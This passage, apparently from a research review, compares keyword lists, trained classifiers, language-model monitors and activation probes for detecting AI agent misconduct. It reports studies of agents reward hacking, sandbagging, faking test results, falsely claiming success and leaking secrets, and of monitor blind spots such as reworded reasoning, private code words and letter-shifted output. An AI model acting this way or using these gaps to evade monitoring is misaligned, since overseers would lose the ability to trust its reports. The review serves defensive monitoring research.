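| hide | 20 | 3.91 | 1.0 |
| reviewer | 50 | 3.00 | 0.5 |
| green | 125 | 2.08 | −0.2 |
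| tests | 250 | 1.39 | −0.5 |

"Kill the orphaned child process and retry" gets −3 + (0.3 × 2.30) − (0.8 × 1.61) = −3.60, a probability of about 3%. "I will hide this failure from the reviewer" gets 92%. The negative weight on "process" acts as an exception rule that nobody had to write, but it has the same flaw as a written one, since "Kill the logging process first" also gets 3%. The two lines are identical under these weights. The classifier also ignores word order, although many versions count pairs of adjacent words as well as single words.

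A fine-tuned text classifier starts as a model that has learned word usage from a large body of text, and developers then train it further on labelled transcripts. It represents each word according to the words around it, so it can learn to tell the logging process from the orphaned one. It can also recognise a synonym that was missing from the labelled examples, if people use both words in similar contexts. But it needs labels that reflect the distinction between the two processes, and many of these models can read only a short stretch of text.

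A language-model monitor needs labelled examples only for testing. An analyst describes in plain language the conduct to look for and supplies the transcript, along with facts such as the rules of the task. The monitor can then compare what the agent wrote with what the agent did.

In principle, the four invented log lines from the start would fare like this:

| Log line | Weighted word counts | Fine-tuned classifier | Language-model monitor |
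|---|---|---|---|
| "Kill the orphaned child process and retry" | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
| "I will hide this failure from the reviewer" | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| "The scoreboard only counts green, so green it is" | Missed | Flagged if the training data had similar lines | Flagged if the monitor also sees the faked test |
| "All tests pass; pushing the branch" | Left alone | Left alone | Left alone if the test output agrees |

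The last line is harmless only if the tests passed, because an agent that faked the result could write the same words. A monitor needs the test files and their output to tell these cases apart. None of the three methods can establish a fact missing from the record, such as whether someone gave the agent permission.

### Early comparisons with human labels

Researchers who study jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot, need to know which attempts succeeded. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six ways of deciding this. Three experts labelled 200 jailbreak prompts and the responses to them, and the researchers added 100 harmless examples from XSTest.

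| Method | Agreement with labels | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench's Llama-2-13B | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 with instructions | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B with instructions | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

String matching and GPT-4 missed the same share of harmful responses, but GPT-4 raised fewer false alarms. The string matcher counts any answer without a stock refusal as harmful, so it flags helpful answers to innocent questions. Llama Guard, a model fine-tuned for moderation, raised slightly fewer false alarms than GPT-4 but missed most of the harmful responses.

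*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports the same pattern on 100 responses. Its percentages imply that GPT-4 and a keyword method each missed five of the 38 harmful responses, but the keyword method flagged 33 of the 62 harmless ones, compared with three for GPT-4. Both studies used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and judged single responses, which are much easier to read than an agent's transcript.

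### Comparisons on agent transcripts

On agent transcripts, the simplest classifier has sometimes beaten language models. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied "false success", in which an agent tells a customer it has done something, such as issuing a refund, when the records show it hasn't. On a ranking score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a TF-IDF classifier reached 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. None of the five language models scored above 0.65 with any of the instructions tried, even when given the full task specification. The language models tended to accept confident closing messages. The classifier took about a millisecond per transcript.

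This result probably overstates the gap. Only the classifiers had trained on labelled examples. The labels also depended on word patterns, since a failed run counted as a false success only if its last message contained wording such as "successfully" or "all set". Every positive example therefore contained the kind of language that misled the monitors, but the successful runs used for comparison weren't filtered this way. The classifier's score barely changed when Advani removed the 30 strongest trigger words from its vocabulary, but related words could still have provided the same signal.

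In a second test in the same paper, on agents that operate personal apps, the classifier scored 0.95 and the best language model scored 0.54. This gap is not evidence against the language models, because they were asked whether the agent had completed its task, and it had failed in all 200 runs they judged. The agent claimed success in half of those runs and admitted failure in the other half. The right answer was always no, so a perfect monitor would have scored about 0.5.

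Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, made a better-matched comparison. They trained a small neural network on transcripts of agents doing command-line tasks, then compared it with GPT-5.4 on the same 442 test transcripts. With thresholds that flagged 5% of honest runs, the network caught 91% of the cheating runs and GPT-5.4 caught 71%. The researchers' rough estimate of the cost works out to about $10,000 per million transcripts for GPT-5.4 and $1 for the network.

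The network relied heavily on what agents wrote about their actions. Across the full test set, its ranking score fell from 0.95 to 0.62 without that text, and a version trained without it reached 0.76. The network had also learned to recognise cheating partly by agents' wording, as a word list does. When another model reworded the reasoning in 30 detected transcripts in neutral technical language and left the commands unchanged, the network missed seven of them.

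*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) gives another reason to check what a classifier has learned. In that paper, a TF-IDF classifier that read one turn at a time found the turn containing the error in 82 of 163 failed runs. Always guessing the third turn would have found it in 42.

The text given to a language-model monitor can matter more than the choice of model. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged, so a 14-billion-parameter model given only the customer's request and the reply received the same text with or without the fault. It flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the kind of fault, and flagged the correct versions equally often. When Mohammadi instructed the same model to check each step, it caught every fault of those four kinds and flagged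 none of 100 correct runs.

METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) tested monitors on real, messier transcripts that people had reviewed. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. METR could handle that many false alarms because it was checking a limited number of evaluation runs. In the example of a million transcripts with 100 cases of misconduct, the rates for reward hacking would produce 87 correct flags and about 50,000 false ones, a precision of 0.17%, compared with 0.3% for the invented word list.

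Monitors also miss cases that look obvious. In one of METR's examples, an agent was asked to speed up a program but altered the clock instead. A keyword search for "scorer" would have found its comment about shrinking "the notion of time seen by the scorer", but OpenAI's o4-mini gave the transcript a suspicion score of zero on the grounds that the agent had not interfered with any timers.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that models missed cheating when they relied too much on the user's approval or the agent's own account, or when they mistook a sham solution for poor engineering. Clearer targets are easier to judge, and *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made one false accusation and had no known misses on unambiguous programming-contest problems. Dubois and colleagues replaced their keyword search for refusals with a language-model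 scanner, which scored 0.998 out of 1 on a measure combining precision and recall, although a single researcher had labelled the test transcripts. They still had to widen the scanner's definition of refusal, because some agents gave up and claimed the task was impossible.

Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 93.6% of runs, but each matched the human label in only 19 of 25 audited cases. The audit targeted disagreements, so it doesn't give an overall error rate, but people also rejected the models' shared verdict in five of 23 cases. A commenter on *building black box scheming monitors* raised the related concern that when language models label test data, the monitors being tested may favour the same transcripts as the monitors that supplied the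 labels, making the test circular.

### How learned systems inherit word-level errors

A classifier can still depend on a word list if the list was used to choose its training examples. Every tweet that Davidson and colleagues labelled contained a term from the Hatebase list, so a classifier trained only on those tweets would have no examples of hate speech that avoided the list. Test data can have the same problem. To find real examples of reward hacking, METR searched transcripts for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", and also looked for suspicious scores. If the keyword searches supplied many of the examples, plainly worded cheating will be overrepresented and the test will overstate monitors' recall. Suspicious scores are a better source because they don't depend on what the agent wrote.

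Harmless words can also become associated with a label. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes a hate-speech dataset in which one author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and one author wrote 90% of the racist ones. A classifier trained on it could learn an author's favourite words instead of what makes a tweet hateful. Belenky and colleagues found a more obvious clue in their agent data, where some transcripts still contained the prompt that told the agent to cheat. A simple word-count classifier could score about 0.97 from the first two actions alone. They excluded the transcripts that contained the prompt.

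Commercial moderation systems make both kinds of error. Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five services in 2024. The table gives results for four of them on long comments with explicit abuse and on partly machine-written posts with implicit hate, which conveys contempt without slurs. It omits OpenAI's service because the published accuracy on the implicit posts doesn't match the error rates.

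| Service | Explicit: harmless flagged | Explicit: hateful missed | Implicit: harmless flagged | Implicit: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

The services often relied on words that name a group, such as "black", and flagged too many reclaimed slurs and replies that challenged hate. In one set of 400 posts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service flagged 385. Some misses were due to the threshold rather than the model. Perspective API missed three quarters of the implicit hate but had a ranking score of 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught more of it but raised more false alarms.

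Classifiers can also learn to associate a dialect with a label. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that features of African American English correlated more strongly with hate-speech labels than features of what they called White-aligned English. A classifier that learns this correlation will be more likely to flag harmless posts in the dialect. Researchers have since tried several ways to reduce the bias, and the right one depends on its source. If the labels are correct but the data contain too few harmless posts in the dialect, adding more can help. If annotators mistook ordinary dialect for abuse, adding posts labelled the same way will repeat the mistake, so someone has to correct the labels. Hartmann and colleagues chose datasets that differ in length and explicitness, not dialect, so their results don't show whether commercial services have solved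 this problem.

Language-model monitors can make a similar mistake about agents. In Belenky and colleagues' data, GPT-5.4 gave a median suspicion score of 0.94 to runs in which an agent had been told to cheat but wasn't rewarded for cheating, compared with 0.05 for ordinary honest runs. The researchers treat these agents as having refused, and think GPT-5.4 was reacting to the agents' discussion of the instruction. If so, it confused use and mention, but some of the agents may have tried to cheat and failed.

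If "fauxpass" never occurred in the training data, a TF-IDF classifier has no weight for it and ignores it. Abbasi and colleagues measured a similar effect with the names of tools that agents call. Once fewer than about half the tool calls in a test involved tools seen in training, detectors that had ranked higher fell behind the others. One detector had a placeholder for unknown tools, but its training data contained no unknown tools, so training never gave the placeholder a useful value. When some known names were randomly replaced with the placeholder during training, that detector no longer fell behind.

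No detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained on one benchmark did better than chance on a second, although one design scored 0.996 when they trained and tested it on the second. A language-model monitor trained on neither benchmark scored 0.93. It read the user's request and the agent's actions, and judged whether each action served a goal the user hadn't set. This is the best evidence here for preferring language models when vocabulary changes. But when the monitor ran on an open model and 2% of runs were hijacked, its precision was only 0.096, or about nine false alerts for every true one.

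### How developers and institutes monitor agents

CAISI had too many old evaluation transcripts for people to read, so it used language models to search them for cheating. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, each model received the full transcript, the original score, the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat with examples of what did and didn't count. Three models gave confidence ratings from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases whose ratings averaged at least 5. Hamin and Edelman report that cheating produced a successful solution in at least 0.3% of logs on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench and at least 4.8% of logs on an internal version of CVE-Bench, another cybersecurity benchmark.

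CAISI began with deliberately oversensitive reviewers and reduced false positives later, because it was more worried about missing a kind of cheating altogether. *FrogNano* (2026) applied simple rules first, then had a language model review what they flagged. It warned the model that "most candidates are false positives" and instructed it to discard unclear cases. That warning may lead the model to discard real cases, adding to those the rules missed.

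OpenAI said in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 Thinking was monitoring 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, with access to the agents' reasoning and tool calls, and that the more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. The trade publication IT Brief UK reported that the system had covered tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations had triggered moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none had reached the highest level of severity.

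So few alerts mean false positives at those levels were rare, but they don't show how much the monitor missed. OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported independently. GovAI points out that this reveals little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. It recommends that companies publish the share of agent output they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer, the share that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. The shares multiply, so if a company monitors 95% of its agent output, 80% of monitored attacks reach a reviewer, and reviewers escalate 90% of those, the company catches about 68% of attacks.

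Cheaper models can make wide coverage affordable. *AutoRAS* (2026) compared four models with human answers to 900 yes-or-no questions about failures in 100 transcripts. DeepSeek-V3.2 matched 96.2% of the human answers for $0.17, and GPT-5.4 matched 96.4% for $4.89. The transcripts came from question-answering and mathematics tasks, and accuracy can be high simply because most of the answers are no.

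### Would a glossary help?

Agents on the July 2026 message board used "poisoned" to mean having seen an answer illegitimately. An analyst could explain this to a language-model monitor just by adding a glossary to its instructions, whereas a TF-IDF classifier would need new training examples.

CAISI's experience suggests that extra information can help reviewers judge transcripts. Its reviewers often mistook legitimate solutions for cheating, but CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that their reliability "improved significantly" once they had the intended solutions. Clearer task rules also reduced false positives. CAISI gives no figures, and it tested solutions and rules rather than definitions of unfamiliar words, but definitions would also supply knowledge that the transcript leaves out.

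METR tested odd wording more directly by having a language model rewrite agents' reasoning to be shorter, vaguer, full of digressions or partly in other languages. Monitors did about as well as they had on the original text. For reward hacking, this is weak evidence that the monitors understood the rewritten text, because hiding the reasoning altogether also made little difference. The sandbagging result is stronger evidence, since monitors did worse without the reasoning. In both cases, the rewriting made the text harder to follow but did not give words private meanings.

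Longer context could help a monitor work out what a word means. If an agent explains in message 12 that "gardening" means deleting records, a monitor that sees only message 900 will miss the explanation. Dubois and colleagues recommend splitting long transcripts into pieces because models can overlook details in long texts, but splitting makes it more likely that a monitor will miss an explanation like this. METR repeated the first five messages in every piece, which preserves the task description but not a definition that comes later. Dubois and colleagues list the effect of transcript length on reliability as an open question. More text doesn't guarantee better judgment, as the errors in the model-run sweeps of the July transcripts showed.

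A glossary could also make a monitor flag more transcripts without making it better at distinguishing misconduct from innocent use. When Chance and Chang added a sentence about reclaimed slurs to a moderation model's policy, the model became more lenient towards derogatory posts too. A good test would give a monitor the same transcripts with no glossary, with a correct one, and with one that lists the same words but defines them wrongly. Half the transcripts would use the words for misconduct and half innocently. If the wrong definitions changed the flags as much as the right ones, the monitor would be treating the glossary as a keyword list.

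## Probes that read a model's internal activations

An activation probe works from the numbers a model computes as it processes a transcript, whereas learned classifiers and language-model monitors work from the text itself. Those numbers may reflect what the model took a word to mean, so a probe might still work when the wording is misleading.

### How a linear probe works

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, which a series of layers then revises. The revised numbers are the token's activations. Google's Gemma 2 9B, for example, has 3,584 of them per token at each layer. The layers mix in information from earlier tokens, so the activations for "kill" also depend on the words before it.

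A linear probe is the same logistic regression that a TF-IDF classifier uses, with the activations at one layer in place of word counts:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w contains a weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ turns the weighted sum into a probability as before.

To build a probe, an analyst collects examples labelled as misconduct or harmless, runs them through the model, and saves the activations at a chosen layer. A program then looks for the weights that minimise the sum of −ln p over the misconduct examples and −ln(1 − p) over the harmless ones, where p is the probe's score for each example. A misconduct example with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to this sum, while one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.30. The analyst usually repeats this for several layers and keeps the layer whose probe works best on examples not used in the fitting.

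Suppose a toy model has three activations per token, and fitting the probe gives weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and bias b = −1. The probe uses the activations at the last token of each line.

| Log line | h | w·h + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Kill the orphaned child process" | (0.2, 1.5, 0.4) | −1.9 | 13% |
| "Kill the logging process first" | (1.4, 0.3, 0.6) | 1.8 | 86% |

The word-count classifier in the earlier example gave both of these commands about 3%. Whether a probe can tell them apart depends on which token it reads, because most language models compute a token's activations only from that token and the ones before it. If both commands follow the same text, their activations at "Kill" are identical, so a probe applied there couldn't distinguish them.

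A transcript has many tokens, so the analyst also has to decide how to combine their activations or scores. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) averaged the activations over the whole prompt. Averaging can hide a short passage. If one token in 1,000 scores 90% and the rest score 5%, the average score is about 5.1%. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) scored every token of an agent's reasoning and kept the highest score. This preserves a brief signal but creates more chances for a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless text of 10,000 tokens would be flagged about 63% of the time.

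The last step is to choose the threshold, preferably using harmless transcripts that the probe wasn't trained on. Raghav aimed to flag about 5% of the runs in which an agent never broke its rule, but a threshold chosen on the training runs flagged 29% of such runs in the test.

### Why a probe might see past the wording

Activations depend on context, so the technical and violent senses of "kill" can produce different activations. A probe might also recognise a familiar concept under an unfamiliar name. If a model has come to use "gardening" to mean deleting records, its activations for "gardening" and "delete" may be similar in some respects, and a probe trained on "delete" could then flag "gardening" too. The machine-only synonyms found in the experiment with invented words make this plausible, since they show that a model can treat words as equivalent when people wouldn't.

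This would work only if the activations came from a model that knew the private meaning. If an analyst ran the transcript through another model, the activations would probably reflect the ordinary meaning of "gardening".

A probe can also fit its training data by using features simpler than meaning. Activations carry information about spelling, sentence structure and topic too, and training uses whatever separates the labelled examples. If "hack" appears in every example of misconduct and in no others, a probe can score perfectly by detecting that word. Checking for this requires comparing probes with classifiers trained only on the text, and testing both on examples where the usual words are misleading.

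### Probes and text classifiers on the same data

Raghav's experiment included such a comparison. One agent held a secret, such as a token for deploying software, and had orders never to share it. A second agent kept asking for it, for up to 20 rounds. The first agent often refused several times and then gave in. Each time the first agent was about to write, the probe estimated whether the text would contain the secret. Two other tools made the same estimate: Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions about a text, and a TF-IDF classifier trained on the same labelled examples as the probe. Raghav masked the secret in the text that Jev and the classifier received.

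In Raghav's test runs with the model Qwen3-32B, the probe had a ranking score of 0.98, the TF-IDF classifier 0.96 and Jev 0.75. The classifier came close to the probe without using activations, so most of the probe's advantage over Jev came from training on labelled examples. In the development runs, the probe had a small, consistent lead over the classifier, of 0.035 on Qwen3-32B and 0.043 on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

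The probe's threshold was set to flag 5% of calls in runs where nobody asked for the secret. At that threshold, it caught 31 of the 38 leaks, or 82%, and 24% of its flags were correct. About 2% of the calls in that test were leaks. If leaks made up one call in 10,000 and the error rates stayed the same, the probe would raise roughly 670 false flags for every correct one.

The warning also came late. When Raghav trained a probe to predict a leak one call earlier, its score on Qwen3-32B fell to 0.75 in the development runs, and a probe that predicted whether a run would ever leak scored 0.53, which is close to chance.

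Word counts suit this task because an agent that has just read the secret and received a certain kind of request is more likely to leak it. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) studied a task that word counts should handle badly. Their agents moved files, some of which were locked. Occasional messages reported that a file's lock had been toggled, but not whether the file was now locked. To work out the current state, a reader had to take the last stated value and reverse it once for each toggle since.

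On Qwen3-8B, linear probes for the state of each lock had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.77 for TF-IDF. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on locked files and on unlocked ones, so guessing gives 0.5.) The difference was 1.6 percentage points, with an interval from −0.4 to 3.7, so it could easily be zero. Repeating the last stated value scored 0.76, and a short program that replayed the events was always right.

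The two methods differ in a way these averages don't show. Mouseli and Moayedi also made 122 pairs of histories that were identical except that a file started locked in one and unlocked in the other. The file was then toggled once, so the history that said "locked" ended with an unlocked file. TF-IDF ranked every pair incorrectly because the word it relied on was now out of date. The probes ranked between 11% and 51% of the pairs correctly, depending on the layer. In the later layers, the probes no longer just followed the written word, but they did no better than chance. On the newer Qwen3.5-9B, the probe on the best of six layers ranked 65% of 65 pairs correctly, which is only slight evidence that it does better than chance. Both models are small, and larger ones may track such changes more reliably.

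### What happens on unfamiliar data

The strongest evidence that probes can learn surface patterns comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, using one dataset of each. The probes were more than 98% accurate on further examples from the same datasets. But a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. Probes trained on activations from the first layer, where the model has done little processing of context, scored 94% to 98%.

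The probes did far worse on harmful requests from other datasets, catching between 0% and 31% of those in one called HarmBench. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of the resulting sentences. When GPT-4o paraphrased the innocent sentences to change their structure, the probes cleared 83% to 100% of them.

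The probes therefore relied heavily on sentence structure and also on alarming words. On the safe prompts from XSTest, such as the one about killing a Python process, 40% to 80% of the probes' verdicts were false alarms. When asked directly, the models themselves classified 96.5% or more of ordinary harmful and harmless requests correctly, so they had information that the probes weren't using. Wang and colleagues didn't report how the models judged the altered sentences, which would have been a fairer comparison.

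David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, got better results from probes on new data. They used 13 datasets and tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. On HarmBench, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had a ranking score of 0.81. Wang and colleagues had found that probes on Llama models of the same size and generation caught at most 29% of HarmBench. These results are compatible because David and Fomin trained on more varied data and measured ranking. A probe can rank most harmful requests above most harmless ones and still miss the harmful ones if its threshold is too high for the new data.

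David and Fomin also improved the probes' scores by adding a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the message as malicious or benign. They applied the probe at the end of the instruction. The system then discarded the instruction, so it didn't affect the model's reply. The HarmBench score rose to 0.91, and the average gain across datasets was 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen, which had less room to improve. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well, so the gain didn't depend on naming the harm. They didn't compare the probes with a trained text classifier.

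The most striking positive result has the same gap. *NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) presents probes for agents that hold private information and may share only some of it, such as a medical assistant talking to an insurance agent. On single requests, the probe caught every attempt to get forbidden information and raised no false alarms. Llama Guard also caught every attempt but flagged 76% of the harmless requests.

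In one test, Das and Fioretto told the agent to shift every letter of its answer three places back in the alphabet, which turns "cancer" into "zxkzbo". A filter that looks for a diagnosis in the answer would find nothing, while the probe remained highly accurate. But the probe was using activations from the request, which was still in plain English. A text classifier that checked the request might have done just as well. The test is a good reason to check an agent's input as well as its output, but it doesn't show that activations contain something the text lacks.

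The perfect score on single requests also warrants some caution. The insurance data paired 80 requests with 200 patient records to make 16,000 examples. Das and Fioretto ensured that no pair appeared in both the training and test data, but apparently didn't do the same for requests, so the probe could have been tested on requests it had already seen in training with a different patient's record.

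Their results on longer conversations are better evidence that a probe can cope with new attacks. There, the probe scored the change in activations from one turn to the next and added up the scores:

C(t) = Σ w·(h(k) − h(k−1)) = w·(h(t) − h(0))

The intermediate terms cancel, so the total measures how far the conversation has moved the model in the direction the probe associates with an attack. With the threshold set at zero, probes trained on one style of attack caught every attack in two other styles within five turns, though those attacks were still aimed at the same kinds of information. A general probe for harmful requests never exceeded 65% accuracy on the insurance data. The directions that probes learned for insurance and for appointment scheduling were almost unrelated, so a probe for one kind of misconduct may be of little use for another.

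### Why the results differ

The studies differ in what their labels recorded and in how closely the test data resembled the training data.

| Study | What the label recorded | Main test data | Probe compared with trained text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghav | Whether the next output contained the secret | New runs of the same scenarios | 0.98 and 0.96 (ranking) |
| Mouseli and Moayedi | Whether a file was locked | New runs of the same task | 0.79 and 0.77 (balanced accuracy) |
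| Wang and colleagues | Which dataset a request came from | The same datasets, then others | Over 98% and 84–100% (same datasets) |
| Das and Fioretto | Whether a request sought forbidden information | Mostly the same kinds of request | Not compared |

In a training set used by Wang and colleagues, all the examples labelled "harmful" came from one source and all the harmless ones came from another. Any consistent difference in phrasing between the two sources therefore predicted the label as well as harm did, and the probe could learn the phrasing instead. More varied training data makes such a shortcut less reliable, which probably explains part of David and Fomin's better results.

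Raghav's label was exact, but it didn't record whether the agent had permission. In further runs where the agent shared the secret just after reading it, the probe flagged at least 97% of the disclosures, whether or not the rules allowed them. Changing the rule in saved transcripts to permit sharing left the typical score unchanged. The word "dump" causes the same problem in a keyword list, because copying a database looks the same with or without authorisation. A probe is unlikely to learn the difference unless its training examples include both authorised and unauthorised cases.

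A text classifier can do almost as well as a probe when the deciding clue is in the words. Word counts can fail completely when the answer depends on combining several events, but the linear probes have so far barely beaten chance in those cases. None of these comparisons tested the most important case for private vocabulary, in which the model has information about a word's meaning that the text classifier has no way to learn.

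### An experiment that separates wording from conduct

Researchers could test this by combining alarming or mild wording with misconduct or harmless conduct, as the four invented log lines do. They could have agents complete a set of tasks, some honestly and some by cheating, and then prepare two versions of each transcript with the same commands and outputs. The agent would describe its actions in alarming language in one version and in mild language in the other.

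Researchers would train a probe, a TF-IDF classifier and a fine-tuned text classifier on equal numbers of runs from each combination of alarming or mild wording with misconduct or harmless behavior, so that a detector that used only the wording would be right half the time. They would train a second set of detectors only on misconduct with alarming wording and harmless runs with mild wording, because collections gathered by keyword search tend to look like that. They would then test every detector, along with a keyword list and a language-model monitor, on the same transcripts, from tasks that weren't in the training data.

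Suppose the probe flagged these shares of the test transcripts:

| | Misconduct | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming wording | 90% | 50% |
| Mild wording | 60% | 10% |

Its accuracy would be 72.5%. The effects of conduct and wording on its flags would be

conduct = [(90 − 50) + (60 − 10)] / 2 = 45 points

wording = [(90 − 60) + (50 − 10)] / 2 = 35 points

so the wording would matter almost as much as what the agent did. A detector of conduct alone would have a wording effect of zero. Comparing these two figures across the detectors would reveal much more than comparing their accuracy.

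The researchers would then remove from the training data every word that the test transcripts used to describe the conduct, together with its obvious synonyms, and repeat the test. If the probe's conduct effect shrank less than the text classifiers' did, the probe would be detecting something more general than vocabulary. The fine-tuned classifier is an important comparison because its earlier training already taught it many synonyms.

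Researchers could test whether a probe detects the meaning of private vocabulary by comparing three copies of one model. They would teach the first copy that "fauxpass" means a faked test result, teach the second that it means a test skipped with permission, and leave the third alone. All three would process the same transcripts, and the same probe would score their activations. A classifier that reads only the text would give identical scores for all three copies. If the probe flagged "fauxpass" much more often in the first copy than in the other two, it would be detecting a meaning that the text doesn't contain. The second copy is needed because teaching a model any new word might make that word stand out in its activations.

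### Access, new versions and scarce examples

Probes need access to a model's internals. Raghav could rerun saved prompts and record the activations because both models were open-weight. An outside investigator who has only transcripts from a closed model can't do this, but the company that runs the model can. A probe adds very little computation because the agent computes the activations anyway. In Das and Fioretto's multi-turn tests, their probe added about 0.06 milliseconds per turn, compared with 379 for Llama Guard.

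Probes need little computation, so they are attractive as a first check on every transcript. Oldfield and colleagues start with a linear probe and add more complex calculations only when its score is near the middle, for example between 20% and 80%. This saves computation on easy cases, but if the linear probe gives actual misconduct a score of 5%, the check ends and the misconduct is missed. A language model that reviews only keyword matches likewise can't catch misconduct that the keywords miss.

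A new version of a model may also require a new probe. When Das and Fioretto trained probes on the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B and applied them to the version trained to follow instructions, accuracy fell at most layers. They recommend retraining after any fine-tuning. A keyword list can still run unchanged on the new version's transcripts, though its recall may drop.

Retraining takes labelled examples, and a company may have only a few confirmed cases of serious misconduct. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on one to ten positive examples. They paired these with either an equal number of negative examples or all the negatives they had (1,750 for detecting spam and 340 for detecting dishonest answers). For the five best types of probe, the extra negatives raised the ranking score by about 0.05 on both tasks.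 With the threshold set to flag 1% of negatives, recall rose by 9 percentage points for spam and 3 for dishonesty.

A language model also wrote additional positive examples for the spam task. Doubling the positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling them with real ones. Increasing them by a factor of 10 or 20 reduced performance, probably because the probes began to learn the style of the artificial examples.

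These results are encouraging for companies with plenty of harmless transcripts, but "reliable" in the title is too strong for agent monitoring. Spam is an easy category for a language model. On text messages instead of email, training with the extra negatives slightly reduced recall. Having only a handful of positives also increases the risk that the probe learns to detect a word instead of the behavior. If all three known cases of record deletion call it "gardening", a probe that detects the word will fit those examples as well as one that detects the deletion.

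### Making a probe's alarms readable

A keyword monitor can show the reviewer which word caused it to flag a transcript, but a linear probe shows only that a weighted sum of thousands of numbers was too high. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) try to make probes easier to understand by using sparse autoencoders, programs that convert activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to something a person can describe, such as an offer of a prize.

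GateWatch records whether each feature is active and combines a few features into a rule using AND, OR, NOT and XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). In the paper's example, a spam detector flags "Get your free prize", which contains an offer, but not "Thanks, John", which ends with a name. A reviewer can read the whole rule and might notice if it relies on a quirk of the training data.

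Across 24 classification tasks on Gemma 2 9B, GateWatch's rules averaged 80.5% accuracy, with an average of 3.8 features and 3.5 logical operations per rule. The best ordinary probes averaged 83.8%, and probes that could use all 16,384 features from one layer averaged 81.7%. This comparison favours GateWatch because its rules could use every layer and token, while the other probes used only the last token at layer 20. When GateWatch was limited to the same token and layer, its accuracy was 7.6 percentage points lower than that of the 16,384-feature probes.

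The feature descriptions, which another program writes, can also be vague or wrong, so a reviewer may read a rule correctly and still misunderstand what it detects. Spanioli and David haven't tested whether people make better decisions with these rules, and they haven't used the rules to monitor live agents.

GateWatch did best on tasks that depend on which concepts occur in a text, such as detecting spam or clickbait, where it beat the 16,384-feature probes by 2.6 points. It trailed them by 5.6 points on tasks that depend on how statements relate to one another, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Detecting much agent misconduct depends on such relations. To recognise a false report that tests passed, for example, a monitor has to compare the agent's claim with the actual test results.
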